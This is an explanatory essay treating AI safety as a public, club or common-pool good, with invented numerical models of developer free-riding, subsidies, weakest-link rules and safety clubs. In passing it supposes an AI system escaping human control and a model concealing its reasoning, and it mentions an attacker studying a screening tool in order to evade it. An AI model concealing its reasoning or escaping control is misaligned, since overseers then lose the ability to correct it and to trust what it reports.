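# AI safety as a public good or a club good

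## Shared AI safety measures and the four kinds of good

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. It often also protects people who don't pay for it. Suppose a developer (a company that trains AI models) spends a month checking whether a new model would help someone attack a water plant, then fixes the weakness it finds. Its users, the people and firms that work with the model directly or inside another product, get a safer tool. Bystanders, who neither develop nor use the model but could be harmed by it, get safer water. If the developer publishes its method, competing developers benefit too.

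How much of this work developers will pay for depends partly on whom they can charge. Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can withhold the benefit, at reasonable cost, from people who do not pay or join. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives rice as an example of a rival good, since two people cannot eat the same grain, and a Bruckner symphony as a non-rival one, since any number of people can enjoy it. A field is excludable because its owner can fence it, but a streetlight is not, because the person who pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from walking in its light. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good.

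| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | **Private good.** Everyday: food. AI: a week of an outside expert's time, spent testing one developer's model | **Club good.** Everyday: a film in a cinema. AI: a misuse-detection tool that only subscribers can run |
| **Not excludable** | **Common-pool good.** Everyday: fish in the open sea. AI: a published set of test questions, which lose their value once developers train on them | **Public good.** Everyday: national defence. AI: a lower chance of a worldwide catastrophe |

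Economists took decades to settle the vocabulary. In 1954 Paul Samuelson defined a "collective consumption good" as one that each person can consume without subtracting from anyone else's consumption, which covers only non-rivalry. The worry about exclusion owes more to Richard Musgrave, who noted in a 1939 footnote that when many people fund a public service, any one of them can cut their contribution without noticeably changing the supply. If everybody reasons this way, the service shrinks. Economists now use the term free-riding for enjoying a shared good while leaving its cost to others. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits Musgrave with joining the two criteria in a single definition in 1969, and traces the four-cell table to a work that he and Peggy Musgrave published in 1973. In 1965 Mancur Olson had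 extended the free-riding argument to all collective action and defined a collective good by the infeasibility of keeping people out. James Buchanan's theory of clubs, also from 1965, dealt with goods that a limited membership shares. In a chapter available online as Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, Buchanan later called the textbook definition of a pure public good "highly restrictive", and few things do meet it, because few are equally available to everyone at no extra cost per person.

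A good can also move from one kind to another as technology and law change. Broadcasters had no easy way to stop anyone with a receiver from listening to the radio until digital technology gave them one. A field is private because courts will enforce the owner's right to it; a fence alone keeps out very few determined people. Cars would stop being excludable if locks became expensive enough or if governments stopped prosecuting theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a suggestion that giving a good away can keep it public, because when a government provides it for free, nobody has a reason to invent a way to charge for it. Likewise, whether many AI safety measures are excludable depends on what a developer chooses to publish and what the law lets it protect.

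### The different things people mean by AI safety

A lower chance of worldwide catastrophe is the clearest example of a public good. If a developer prevents the release of a system that would have escaped human control, everyone alive is safer, and the developer cannot withhold that safety from people who did not contribute. One person's protection does not reduce another's. Nobody can choose a different amount of protection either, so two countries that disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical progress still live with the same risk. Preventing smaller harms benefits fewer people. For example, securing one region's power grid against AI-assisted attacks protects only the people on that grid, whether or not they paid.

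Safety knowledge is harder to classify. Any number of developers can use a technique for detecting when a model conceals its reasoning without diminishing it, but its discoverer can keep it secret or patent it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that intellectual property restricts such techniques only temporarily, and that they end up influencing practice across a field where open preprints and open-source code have been the norm. So safety knowledge can start out excludable and become public later. Secrecy may do the discoverer little harm at first. It mostly harms other people, who go without a protection they could have used at almost no extra expense.

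Developers also have a legitimate reason to keep some safety research secret, because a better understanding of a model's internal workings can help them build a more powerful model as well as oversee the existing one. Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox". They say developers can separate monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms fairly cleanly from capability work, but cannot do the same with much technical research on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend). When a developer withholds a finding that serves both purposes, it may be protecting its commercial lead, the public, or both, and outsiders will struggle to tell which.

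A written test protocol is knowledge, but the expert time needed to carry it out is a private good, because an expert can work for only one client at a time and a contract can keep other clients out. The computing power that tests use is also a private good. A defensive tool, such as a program that screens a model's outputs for signs of an attack, is a club good until extra customers cause delays or security risks. The program can protect a thousand firms as well as it protects ten, and the vendor keeps non-payers out with licences and accounts. The vendor also has to check who its customers are, since an attacker with an account could study the program to evade it.

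*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a public trust that would control access to the text and other data from which developers train models. One argument for the trust is that published test questions can leak into training data. A model may then have seen the answers, so its score no longer measures what it should. Outsiders can seldom check for this, because the tests are often public and the training data often private. The paper does not use the economists' term, but the test questions look like a common-pool good, because nobody can keep developers away from them and training on them makes the test less informative for everyone else. The trust would keep the questions out of the training data it supplies, and could hold the most important evaluations separately.

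The AI industry's reputation seems to fit better as a common-pool resource than as a public good when it comes to accidents, the case that matters here. Every developer gains when the public and lawmakers trust AI companies, and careful developers cannot stop a careless one from benefiting from that trust. Simply benefiting from it uses up nothing, as with a public good. But a company that relies on the trust while neglecting safety, and then causes a serious accident, leaves less of it for the others, much as a boat that overfishes leaves fewer fish.

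Developers could use a certification mark to keep uncertified companies from benefiting from part of their reputation. Chan and colleagues discuss a mark for a different purpose, showing that a company trained only on the trust's data, but the same conditions apply here. Consumers must be able to tell certified companies from the others, some must care about the difference, and the spending of those who care must cover the extra cost of compliance. Chan and colleagues leave this last condition the most open.

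The reliability of a company's own product is the easiest safety improvement to sell. If a model follows instructions more dependably, subscribers get the benefit, and the company can exclude everyone else by requiring a login. Strictly, this is a club good, because one customer's dependable answers don't make another's less dependable. But the company can treat it much like a private good, because customers pay for it and the company keeps the return.

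Blomquist and colleagues list as an open question whether there are safety measures whose benefits a company can reserve through patents and trade secrets, but whose failure would harm outsiders. Such measures surely exist. A hospital that buys a reliable diagnostic model has bought an excludable good. If the model also resists attempts to extract instructions for a weapon, that resistance protects people with no connection to the hospital. Economists call a purchase with both kinds of benefit a mixed good.

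### Who has called AI safety a public good, and what they meant

People have called AI safety a public good for at least a decade, but they have meant quite different things by "AI safety". Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, applied the term to a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human abilities, that is both safe and deployed for the benefit of humanity. In his analysis, one sufficiently good effort could solve the technical problem of controlling such a system for everyone, but sharing the benefits would also require the governments in control of it not to keep them for themselves or their allies. He assumed that governments would lead the development of superintelligence, in contrast to the industry-led AI development of the time.

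Shared gains from superintelligence fit the economic definition of a public good awkwardly. If a government can reserve those gains for its own citizens, they are excludable. But nobody can withhold the reduction in danger that results when governments show restraint. Since a superintelligence could be safe for everyone and still enrich only a few, its safety and the sharing of its gains should be considered separately.

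Chan and colleagues had more ordinary systems in mind, and used "safe" for AI that people can steer and that inhibits clear misuse, such as political violence. They argued that safety in this sense is non-excludable, because nobody has to pay to benefit from a system's safe operation, and non-rival, because any number of people can benefit. The argument works well for misuse, because potential victims of political violence don't need an account with the developer to be protected. It works less well for steerability, which mostly benefits the person steering, who usually does need an account.

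Their main practical concern was data on which answers people prefer. Developers make models less harmful partly by training them on this data, which is expensive to collect. Chan and colleagues expected developers to free-ride on each other's efforts, and wanted the trust to fund such data and release it to everyone. The data is perfectly excludable, since a developer can keep it on its own servers, so releasing it would be a choice to make it public.

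The best-known use of the phrase comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the group met in Venice on 6–8 September 2024, with participants including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. The group issued the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The only reason the scientists gave for the title was that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good", and they did not mention rivalry or excludability.

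This argument works for catastrophe, because removing a danger that reaches everyone benefits everyone, but it doesn't show that the measures the scientists recommended are public goods too. They wanted agreements on emergency preparedness, detailed safety cases from developers before they deploy models whose capabilities pass a set threshold, and new funds for independent research. In the IDAIS text, the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development; the version Gardels quotes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets the target at a third. A developer or a state could buy audits and research staff for itself alone. The scientists also suggested making market access conditional on compliance with global standards, which is a sensible response to non-excludability because a state can deny its market to a developer that ignores the rules,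 even though it can't exclude that developer from the benefits of a safer world.

The most thorough treatment is still the March 2025 report by Blomquist and colleagues from institutions including Oxford, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They compared four international documents from 2024 and found a different candidate for the public good in each. On their reading, the Venice scientists meant safety protocols and verification methods, while the 21 researchers and policy professionals who signed the Manhattan Declaration meant scientific understanding of AI. A Chinese working report released in Shanghai treated the ability to govern AI as the public good, and a United Nations advisory body included knowledge, institutions and infrastructure.

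Blomquist and colleagues proposed three layers of AI safety rather than assigning it to a single kind of good. The technical layer contains the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, which they compare to clean air, along with open-source tests and safety protocols that people can share without depleting them. Unlike clean air, all of these need people to build and maintain them. The knowledge layer contains the scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it. This knowledge may be a public good or merely a means to one, and the expertise to apply it remains concentrated in a few institutions. The institutional layer contains governance frameworks and procedures for responding to incidents. Other organisations can copy a procedure freely, but the skilled staff who make it work are scarce, and an employer can keep them to itself for a time.

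Their most useful observation, which applies to every layer, is that the tools that produce a public good "may themselves be excludable or rivalrous". Everyone can benefit from a safer world, but the chips, specialists and money needed to produce it are private goods. States may also keep safety tools to themselves for a technological advantage, even where sharing would make everyone safer. Showing that the outcome is a public good therefore does not settle how to pay for the inputs.

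Parts of the classification are too loose. It places reliability next to clean air, even though companies sell reliability every day. Blomquist and colleagues also argue that technical safety is non-excludable because developers and states *can* share technical standards globally, but the economic test is whether the owner could withhold them. Much of the confusion in this debate probably comes from the two meanings of "global public good". Diplomats often use the term for something that everyone ought to have, while economists use it for something from which nobody can practicably exclude anyone. A safety technique that a company keeps secret might therefore be a public good in the diplomat's sense but not in the economist's.

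### Satisfaction as net benefit

Knowing which cell a measure belongs in helps to predict who will pay for it. It does not show how well anyone ends up. One way to measure that is satisfaction, defined as what a party gains from the safety provided, minus what it pays for it. For party $i$:

$$S_i = B_i - C_i$$

Here $B_i$ is the value to that party of the safety it receives, and $C_i$ is what it gives up in money, staff time or delay. A developer might gain by avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. Users gain from fewer failures and usually pay through the price of the product. Bystanders face less risk and usually contribute nothing. A party can have high satisfaction while contributing little, and an increase in safety can lower a party's satisfaction if $C_i$ rises faster than $B_i$.

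The kind of good a safety measure provides can affect whether a developer adopts it, as an example with invented figures illustrates. A round of testing costs a developer $3 million. It saves the developer $2 million in expected losses and is worth $4 million to users and $10 million to bystanders. If the developer bears the whole cost, it loses $1 million. A developer that cares only about profit will therefore skip the test, even though testing would leave everyone together $13 million better off. Suppose instead that the developer can reserve the tested version for paying customers and charge them $2 million more in total. The developer then gains $1 million and the users keep $2 million of their benefit, so the test goes ahead. Bystanders still receive $10 million of protection, which is most of the benefit, but the developer cannot charge them for it because it cannot withhold the protection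 from those who refuse to pay.

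## The pure public good model, when nobody can be kept out

In the testing example, the developer went ahead once it could charge its users. In the pure public good model, no developer can charge for safety, and every party enjoys all the safety that anyone pays for. Developers still provide some safety because they benefit from it themselves, but they provide far too little.

### The voluntary equilibrium and Samuelson's condition

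Let $G$ be the total amount of safety, $g_i$ the amount that party $i$ pays for, and $c$ the cost of one unit. Satisfaction is then

$$S_i = B_i(G) - c\,g_i$$

The benefit depends on everyone's contributions, but the cost depends only on the party's own. When a party considers paying for one more unit, it compares $c$ with its marginal benefit $B_i'(G)$, which is what the extra unit is worth to that party alone. It keeps contributing while its marginal benefit is higher than the cost, and stops when

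$$B_i'(G) = c$$

A party whose marginal benefit is already below $c$ contributes nothing. The resulting voluntary equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its contribution while the others keep theirs fixed.

The extra unit also helps everyone else, so it is worth having as long as all the marginal benefits together exceed its cost. The best level of safety therefore satisfies

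$$\sum_i B_i'(G) = c$$

Samuelson's condition, from his 1954 paper, adds up the values people place on a public good, because they all receive the same amount but value it differently. When people buy a private good such as bread, they pay the same price and choose different amounts. According to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009), Samuelson set out the theory in only two and a half pages, and although critics attacked it on several grounds, public goods now appear in almost every textbook on the subject.

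### An example with four developers and six users

In this invented example, four developers each gain $10 \ln G$ from $G$ units of safety, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm and $G$ is at least 1. Each doubling of safety is worth about 6.9 to a developer, so later units are worth less than earlier ones. Three users gain $15 \ln G$ each, and three less exposed users gain $5 \ln G$ each. A unit costs 1. Only developers can do the safety work, because only they can change their models. The users pay nothing.

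A developer's marginal benefit is $10/G$, which equals the cost of 1 when $G = 10$. Voluntary provision stops there because no developer gains by buying more. If the four developers chose a level together, they would set the sum of their marginal benefits equal to the cost, so $40/G = 1$ and $G = 40$. Counting the users as well gives $100/G = 1$, so $G = 100$. At the voluntary level, one more unit would cost 1 and be worth about 10 to developers and users together.

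| Units of safety | Each developer's satisfaction, with equal cost shares | All six users' satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (voluntary) | 20.5 | 138.2 | 220.3 |
| 40 (best for developers) | 26.9 | 221.3 | 328.9 |
| 100 (best for all) | 21.1 | 276.3 | 360.5 |

Each developer would be slightly better off paying for a quarter of the 100 units than it is in the voluntary equilibrium. But none of them can rely on the others to keep paying. Suppose they agree on 40 units and spend 10 each. A developer that then drops out still benefits from the other 30 units, and its satisfaction rises from 26.9 to 34.0. The others have the same incentive to drop out, and once they act on it, the total falls back to 10.

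The model doesn't determine how the developers divide those 10 units. Each might contribute 2.5, or one might contribute all 10. With ten identical developers, the voluntary total is still 10, but their joint optimum rises to 100. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* proves more generally that as identical contributors join, the voluntary total stays constant while the joint optimum grows.

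In principle, personal prices could solve the problem. Under this arrangement, named after the economist Erik Lindahl, each party would pay a price per unit equal to its own marginal benefit at the best level. At 100 units, a developer would pay 0.10 per unit, a highly exposed user 0.15 and a less exposed user 0.05. Together, these payments would cover the cost exactly, and everyone would be better off than at 10 units. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, shows with diagrams why no party in such an equilibrium can be made better off without hurting another.

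The scheme requires someone to find out what safety is worth to each party, and a user can gain by understating it. If a highly exposed user claimed to be a less exposed one, the scheme would provide 90 units instead of 100 and charge that user 5 instead of 15, which would raise the user's satisfaction from 54.1 to 62.5. A shop can respond to such understatement by refusing to sell, but here nobody can withhold the good.

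### Why large parties carry small ones

Olson claimed that when parties of different sizes share a collective good, the large ones pay a disproportionate part of the cost. A large party gains enough to buy some of the good even if nobody else contributes, and the small ones then have little reason to add anything.

Suppose the developers' combined gain in the example stays at $40 \ln G$, but one large developer gains $25 \ln G$ and the other three gain $5 \ln G$ each. The large developer buys 25 units. The small ones would have stopped at a total of 5 units, so they buy none. The large developer receives 62.5% of the developers' benefit but pays the full cost.

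Varian's proof gives the same extreme result, in which the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. In a different version of the model, where giving also depends on wealth, Andreoni showed in 1988 that only the richest contribute when there are many potential contributors (reported in Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*).

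Unequal size is unfair to the large developer but improves safety here by raising the total from 10 units to 25. For the same reason, the example has to assume that users can't buy safety work. If the highly exposed users could commission it at the same price, they would bring the total to 15 and the developers would contribute nothing.

The party with the highest benefit-cost ratio is not always the one that can do the work most cheaply. Suppose a university laboratory could produce safety at half the developers' cost but gained only $4 \ln G$ from it. Alone, it would stop at 8 units. The developers produce 10, so the laboratory produces none, even though everyone would save money if the developers paid it to do the work.

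A large party can also avoid paying for the others if it moves first and they believe it won't pay. Suppose one developer gains $12 \ln G$ and the other three gain $10 \ln G$. If all four choose at once, the first developer pays for 12 units and its satisfaction is 17.8. If it can commit to paying nothing before the others decide, they provide 10 units and its satisfaction is 27.6. Varian finds that taking turns never increases the total under this rule and sometimes reduces it. The developer that gains $25 \ln G$ could not profit from this tactic, because the others would provide only 5 units.

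States may be large enough to act as Olson's large party. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that they could form what Olson called a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it even if others contribute nothing. A great power might enforce safety standards for its own protection and protect other countries too. But Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting alone can contribute to a race that cancels part of the benefit.

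### When a subsidy replaces voluntary spending

In this example, a government can't remedy the shortfall in safety by taxing the four developers and buying safety with the money. Suppose it takes 1 from each developer and buys 4 units. Each developer still wants a total of 10 and can see that 4 are already there, so together they cut their own spending from 10 to 6. The total is still 10, but the government now buys 4 of those units.

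Peter Warr discovered this neutrality in 1983, and *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) generalised it. In their model, a small redistribution of wealth among people who already contribute leaves the total unchanged, because each person changes their contribution by the amount they gain or lose. The result holds only if nobody loses more than they were contributing, since a contribution cannot fall below zero. A large enough tax therefore raises the total. If the government took 5 from each developer in the example and bought 20 units, voluntary spending would stop but the total would double, and each developer's satisfaction would rise from 20.5 to 25.0.

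Unlike buying safety directly, paying part of a developer's safety costs lowers the price the developer faces, but this increases total safety only if the government would not otherwise have spent the money on safety. Suppose the government taxes each developer 2, refunds half of whatever it spends on safety, and spends the remaining revenue on safety itself. When a developer spends 1 more, it gets 0.5 back, but the government then has 0.5 less to spend. The developer has therefore paid 0.5 to add only 0.5 to total safety, which is the same price per unit as before. The total stays at 10, whatever the refund rate, as long as the tax covers the refunds. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, derives the same result algebraically. If the refunds instead come from money that the government would not have spent on safety, the developer pays 0.5 for a full extra unit,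 and voluntary provision rises to 20.

The formal literature is similarly split. *Do Government Subsidies Increase the Private Supply of Public Goods?* (Andreoni and Bergstrom, 1996) compared three models. Tax-financed subsidies definitely increased the supply of the public good in one model, but changes in private giving cancelled out the subsidies in the other two.

Neutrality also weakens when the money comes from outside the group of contributors. In the example, developers would still cut their own spending by 4 units if users paid for 4, but only because the formula makes a developer's demand for safety independent of its wealth. If people want more of the public good as they get richer, as Bergstrom, Blume and Varian assumed, developers would put part of their savings back into safety, and the total would rise. Ley adds that neutrality generally fails when contributors have different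 costs of producing the good, as AI developers surely do.

People also give for reasons the model omits. Andreoni, in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, taxed participants to fund a public good and found that they cut their own contributions by less than the tax. He took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from giving itself. A company that contributes to AI safety might get good publicity or find it easier to recruit researchers.

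Developers could also subsidise one another. If each of the four pledged to pay a quarter of the cost of every unit the others produced, each would bear only a quarter of the cost of its own units. They would keep producing until $10/G = 0.25$, which gives 40 units, their joint optimum. Ley describes a two-stage game of this kind, in which the parties first announce subsidies for each other and then choose their contributions, and every equilibrium is efficient. However, the players must keep their first-stage promises, and AI developers would need a contract or a regulator to make those promises credible.

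*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a public version. The government would insure developers against catastrophic liability and use some of the revenue to top up their contributions to safety research through a formula called quadratic finance. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project with many contributors therefore gets a much larger top-up than a project with one contributor giving the same total. In the invented example, each developer would still contribute 2.5, but the government would add 30, bringing the total to 40.

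The formula counts only the benefits to parties that take part, so by itself it delivers well under 100 units. The liability half of the proposal could close that gap. If developers had to compensate users for their losses, and this raised each developer's stake from $10 \ln G$ to $25 \ln G$, the formula would deliver 100 units. This would require courts or insurers to price the harm correctly. Developers would also have an incentive to split one contribution among several subsidiaries to attract a bigger top-up, a known weakness of quadratic finance.

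### When the least careful or the best developer sets the level

The model so far adds the developers' contributions together. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that many public goods don't work this way. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, just as the lowest stretch of a dyke determines whether the town floods. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

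Suppose the least careful of the four developers sets the level of safety for all of them. If the other three are at 6 units, the fourth has no reason to go to 7, because the overall level would stay at 6. It has no reason to drop to 5 either, because it would lose more in safety than it saved. The same is true of any common level from 1 to 10, so each of these levels is an equilibrium. Above 10, a developer would save more by cutting back than it would lose in safety.

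The highest of these equilibria is best for every developer, so Varian thinks it is the likely outcome. But reaching it requires developers to trust each other. When all of them spend 10, each has a satisfaction of 13.0. If a developer spends 10 while a competitor spends only 1, the developer's satisfaction is −10, because nine of its ten units of work are wasted. A developer that doubts its competitors will therefore spend little. When developers move in turn and can observe each other, Varian finds that only the highest equilibrium remains.

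Since each unit now requires four developers to pay, the developers' joint optimum is where $40/G = 4$, or 10 units, which they can reach without agreeing to make sacrifices. Hirshleifer concluded that the weakest-link rule considerably reduces underprovision. The rule doesn't help users much, however, because once their benefits are counted, the best level is where $100/G = 4$, or 25 units, and no developer will go that far voluntarily.

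Unequal size has the opposite effect under this rule. The industry with one large developer and three small ones provided 25 units when contributions added up. Under the weakest-link rule it provides at most 5, because the small developers stop there. The large developer could pay them to help raise all four to 10 units and still be 7.7 better off after covering their losses. For the same reason, a leading developer might want to give its security tools to smaller competitors. Varian also shows that new entrants tend to make a weakest-link system less reliable if their costs vary, since each may be the worst so far.

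If only the best single effort counts, one developer provides 10 units and the other three contribute nothing. The provider has a satisfaction of 13.0 and each of the others has 23.0, so every developer would prefer someone else to be the provider. They might all wait, or two might unknowingly do the same work.

| Rule | Voluntary level | Best for developers | Best for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up | 10 | 40 | 100 |
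| Least careful developer sets the level | Anything from 1 to 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Best single effort counts | 10, from one developer | 40 | 100 |

In the example, and in Varian's model, the shortfall is as large under the best-shot rule as when contributions add up, but Hirshleifer found it larger under the best-shot rule. The difference probably comes from wealth, since in his setting a developer that pays the full cost alone has less money left and stops sooner than several developers sharing the cost. In experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, participants contributed in turn. The results strongly confirmed their prediction that free-riding would be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

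### Which rule fits which safety measure

The search for ways to misuse a model fits the additive rule fairly well, because each tester who reports a new attack adds to what everyone knows, at least until testers start finding the same ones. Pooled reports of accidents work similarly. Blomquist and colleagues also classify the joint development of assessment standards as additive, but they worry that developers will move to countries with lighter rules. That worry suggests a different classification, because although writing the standard may be a cumulative effort, its protection depends on the laxest country if developers can escape it by moving.

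Safeguards against misuse are closer to the weakest-link rule. Someone who wants help with an attack will try several models and use the one that agrees, so three careful developers offer little protection if a fourth is careless and its model is as capable. The same applies to protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because a thief needs only one good copy. Blomquist and colleagues therefore recommend basic safety and monitoring capacity wherever developers build or deploy AI.

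The pure minimum rule overstates how much the least careful developer matters. A careless developer does little damage if its model is weak, and may do less if it has few customers than if it has many. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses intermediate "weaker-link" rules, under which low contributions matter most but the others still count. These rules produce a single equilibrium, so the wide range of equilibria from 1 to 10 arises only when safety depends entirely on the least careful developer.

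A research breakthrough follows the best-shot rule, since it may need only one excellent laboratory. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Once one team has found and published a workable method, a second discovery adds nothing. Controlling a superintelligence is the same kind of problem, and Wulfsohn expected governments to make a substantial attempt at it if they were not racing each other. But a published method only protects the models that developers apply it to, so safety may still depend on every developer adopting it, including the least willing.

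Agreements not to build or release a dangerous system do not fit neatly under any of the three rules. In Scott Barrett's scheme, which Wulfsohn applied to AI, they are "mutual restraint" goods, like the non-use of nuclear weapons. They resemble weakest-link goods because one violator can spoil the result. But under the weakest-link rule a developer wants to match the others once it trusts them, whereas under mutual restraint it may gain most by breaking the agreement while everyone else keeps it. These agreements therefore need enforcement as well as trust.

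How efforts combine also affects how courts should assign liability. Varian finds that where efforts add up, the party able to reduce the risk most cheaply should face a penalty equal to everyone else's losses. Where the outcome depends on the weakest link, making parties pay for every failure regardless of care does not generally work. He instead recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only parties that fall below it pay. Developers could also use such a standard to predict which of the many possible equilibria to expect.

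### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that developers share all their safety work, but they can keep much of it private. When they do, several may pay to invent the same method, a waste that publishing results would reduce. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that primary research typically has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, which is the standard argument for public grants. It also suggests that governments could require AI companies to buy insurance from a mutual, an insurer owned by its members, which would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. A joint venture can reserve its results for members, and a model in which nobody can be kept out cannot represent that choice.

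The public good model also omits what a developer earns from a safer product. If each unit of safety work brought a developer 0.5 in extra sales, the unit would effectively cost 0.5, and the voluntary level in the example would double to 20. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition generally pushes companies that build products on a language model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, although the language model's provider may still invest too little. The public good model can't produce overinvestment of any kind because it leaves out sales. It also can't include the cost to a developer of losing its lead while it tests.

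How much the sales matter depends on what customers can see. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that companies have an incentive to underinvest in safety if customers can't tell how likely a product is to fail. Chan and colleagues expected developers who spend longer collecting safety data to be less competitive, but said this depends on how consumers respond to safety, which they considered uncertain. So the pure public good model is probably too pessimistic about failures that customers notice, such as a coding assistant that deletes their files.

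The pure public good model fits harm to bystanders better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, which harm victims in ways that don't appear in the developer's accounts. It notes that incentives are even weaker when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The earlier invented example left out bystanders. If they gained a total of $200 \ln G$ from safety, the best level of safety would rise from 100 to 300, but the developers would still stop at 10.

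## The club good model, when non-payers can be kept out

The four developers in the earlier example could not sustain an agreement on 40 units of safety, because any of them could drop out and still benefit from the others' work. They could remove this incentive to leave by doing their safety work in a joint laboratory that shares its results only with those who pay. A developer that left would then have to do its own safety work. It would buy 10 units and its satisfaction would be 13.0, compared with 26.9 as a member. All four therefore join, and safety reaches 40 units without government help.

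The laboratory is a club in the economists' sense. Fraser and Hollander's *On Membership in Clubs* quotes Sandler and Tschirhart's 1980 definition of a club as a voluntary group that benefits from sharing production costs, its members' characteristics, or a good it can withhold from others.

### How much to provide and how many members to admit

The usual example of a club is a shared swimming pool. Each extra member reduces what the others pay, but past a certain number the swimmers get in each other's way. A club therefore has to decide how many members to admit as well as how much of the good to provide.

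Suppose $n$ identical members share the cost of $G$ units equally. Each member's benefit $B(G, n)$ rises with the amount of safety and, once crowding sets in, falls with the number of members. A member's satisfaction is then

$$S = B(G, n) - \frac{cG}{n}$$

Buchanan's condition for how much to provide is

$$n \, \frac{\partial B}{\partial G} = c$$

This is Samuelson's condition again, except that the club adds up the marginal benefits of its members and ignores everyone else's. His condition for how many to admit is

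$$-\frac{\partial B}{\partial n} = \frac{cG}{n^2}$$

The left side is what an existing member loses through crowding when someone joins, and the right side is how much that member's bill falls. The club should keep growing as long as the saving is larger than the loss. Without crowding there is no loss, so the laboratory takes in all four developers. Some economists reserve the term "club good" for goods that become crowded, because the owners of a good that never does have no reason to limit membership except to make people pay.

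Suppose each added member lowers every member's payoff by 5 through crowding. The provision condition gives $G = 10n$, and substituting this into the membership condition gives $5 = 10/n$. The best club therefore has two members and 20 units of safety.

| Members | Units of safety | Each member's satisfaction without crowding | Each member's satisfaction with crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
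| 2 | 20 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 24.0 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 26.9 | 11.9 |

With this much crowding, a member of a four-developer club would be worse off than a developer working alone. The four would instead form two pairs, and each pair would pay for its own 20 units, probably duplicating much of the other's work. A club has to choose its size and its spending together. If a pair had 45 units instead of 20, it would want a third member to help split the larger bill.

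Whether the pairs do better than they would under free-riding depends on where the crowding comes from. In the pure public good model, each developer had a satisfaction of 20.5. If crowding arises whenever four developers use the same work, whether or not they form a club, that figure falls to 5.5 and the pairs do much better. If the crowding comes from running the club, for example through meetings and security checks, the developers would do better to publish everything and accept free-riding.

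The two pairs are stable, meaning that no group of developers could do better by breaking away. With some crowding costs, no arrangement is stable. If each added member costs the others 3.5, three developers can form a club worth 17.0 to each of them, which leaves the fourth with 13.0. The fourth and any one member would gain 32.9 in total as a pair, so the fourth could tempt that member away with 18.0 and still keep 14.9. The two developers left behind, now with 16.5 each, would invite the fourth to form a new club of three, and the cycle could repeat.

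Ellickson, Grodal and colleagues (1999), in *Clubs and the Market*, avoid this instability by assuming a continuum of people, so that every club is tiny compared with society. People buy memberships at market prices, much as they buy other goods. An equilibrium always exists in their model, and the equilibria are exactly the arrangements that no group could improve on by leaving. The theorem gives little assurance that a club of leading AI developers would be stable, because there are only a handful of them.

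An efficient system of clubs can also leave many people out. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellickson, Grodal and colleagues (1997) give an example in which a swimming pool costs 6, people's wealth ranges evenly from 0 to 10, and sharing a pool with one other person halves the enjoyment. People with more than 9 build their own pool, those with 6 to 9 share with one other person, and the poorest 60% go without. The arrangement counts as efficient because no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Safety clubs formed this way would leave out the developers with the least money.

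### What crowding means for AI safety

Using a safety method doesn't wear it out, so crowding in a safety club has to come from something else, possibly the limited time of expert evaluators. If eight developers share one team of testers, each waits longer for a test. The club can fix this by hiring more testers, and it can discourage trivial requests by charging for each test. Under a flat fee for unlimited testing, members would keep requesting tests worth almost nothing to them while others waited.

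In *Two-Tier Pricing of Shared Facilities in a Free-Entry Equilibrium*, Scotchmer (1985) analysed companies that charge for both membership and individual visits. She found that the membership price is small when many companies compete, so its size is a measure of market power. By this reasoning, customers should be suspicious of a testing company that charges a large joining fee on top of its price per test, although the fee might also cover fixed costs such as secure computers.

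Larger clubs are more prone to leaks, a form of crowding that adding testers can't relieve. Suppose a club shares details of an attack that works on all its members' models, and each member independently has a 5% chance per year of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10% with two members, 19% with four and 40% with ten. The club can reduce this risk by tightening security or staying small. It may also have good reason to refuse an outsider who is willing to pay, because admitting someone who can't keep a secret would put every member's models at risk.

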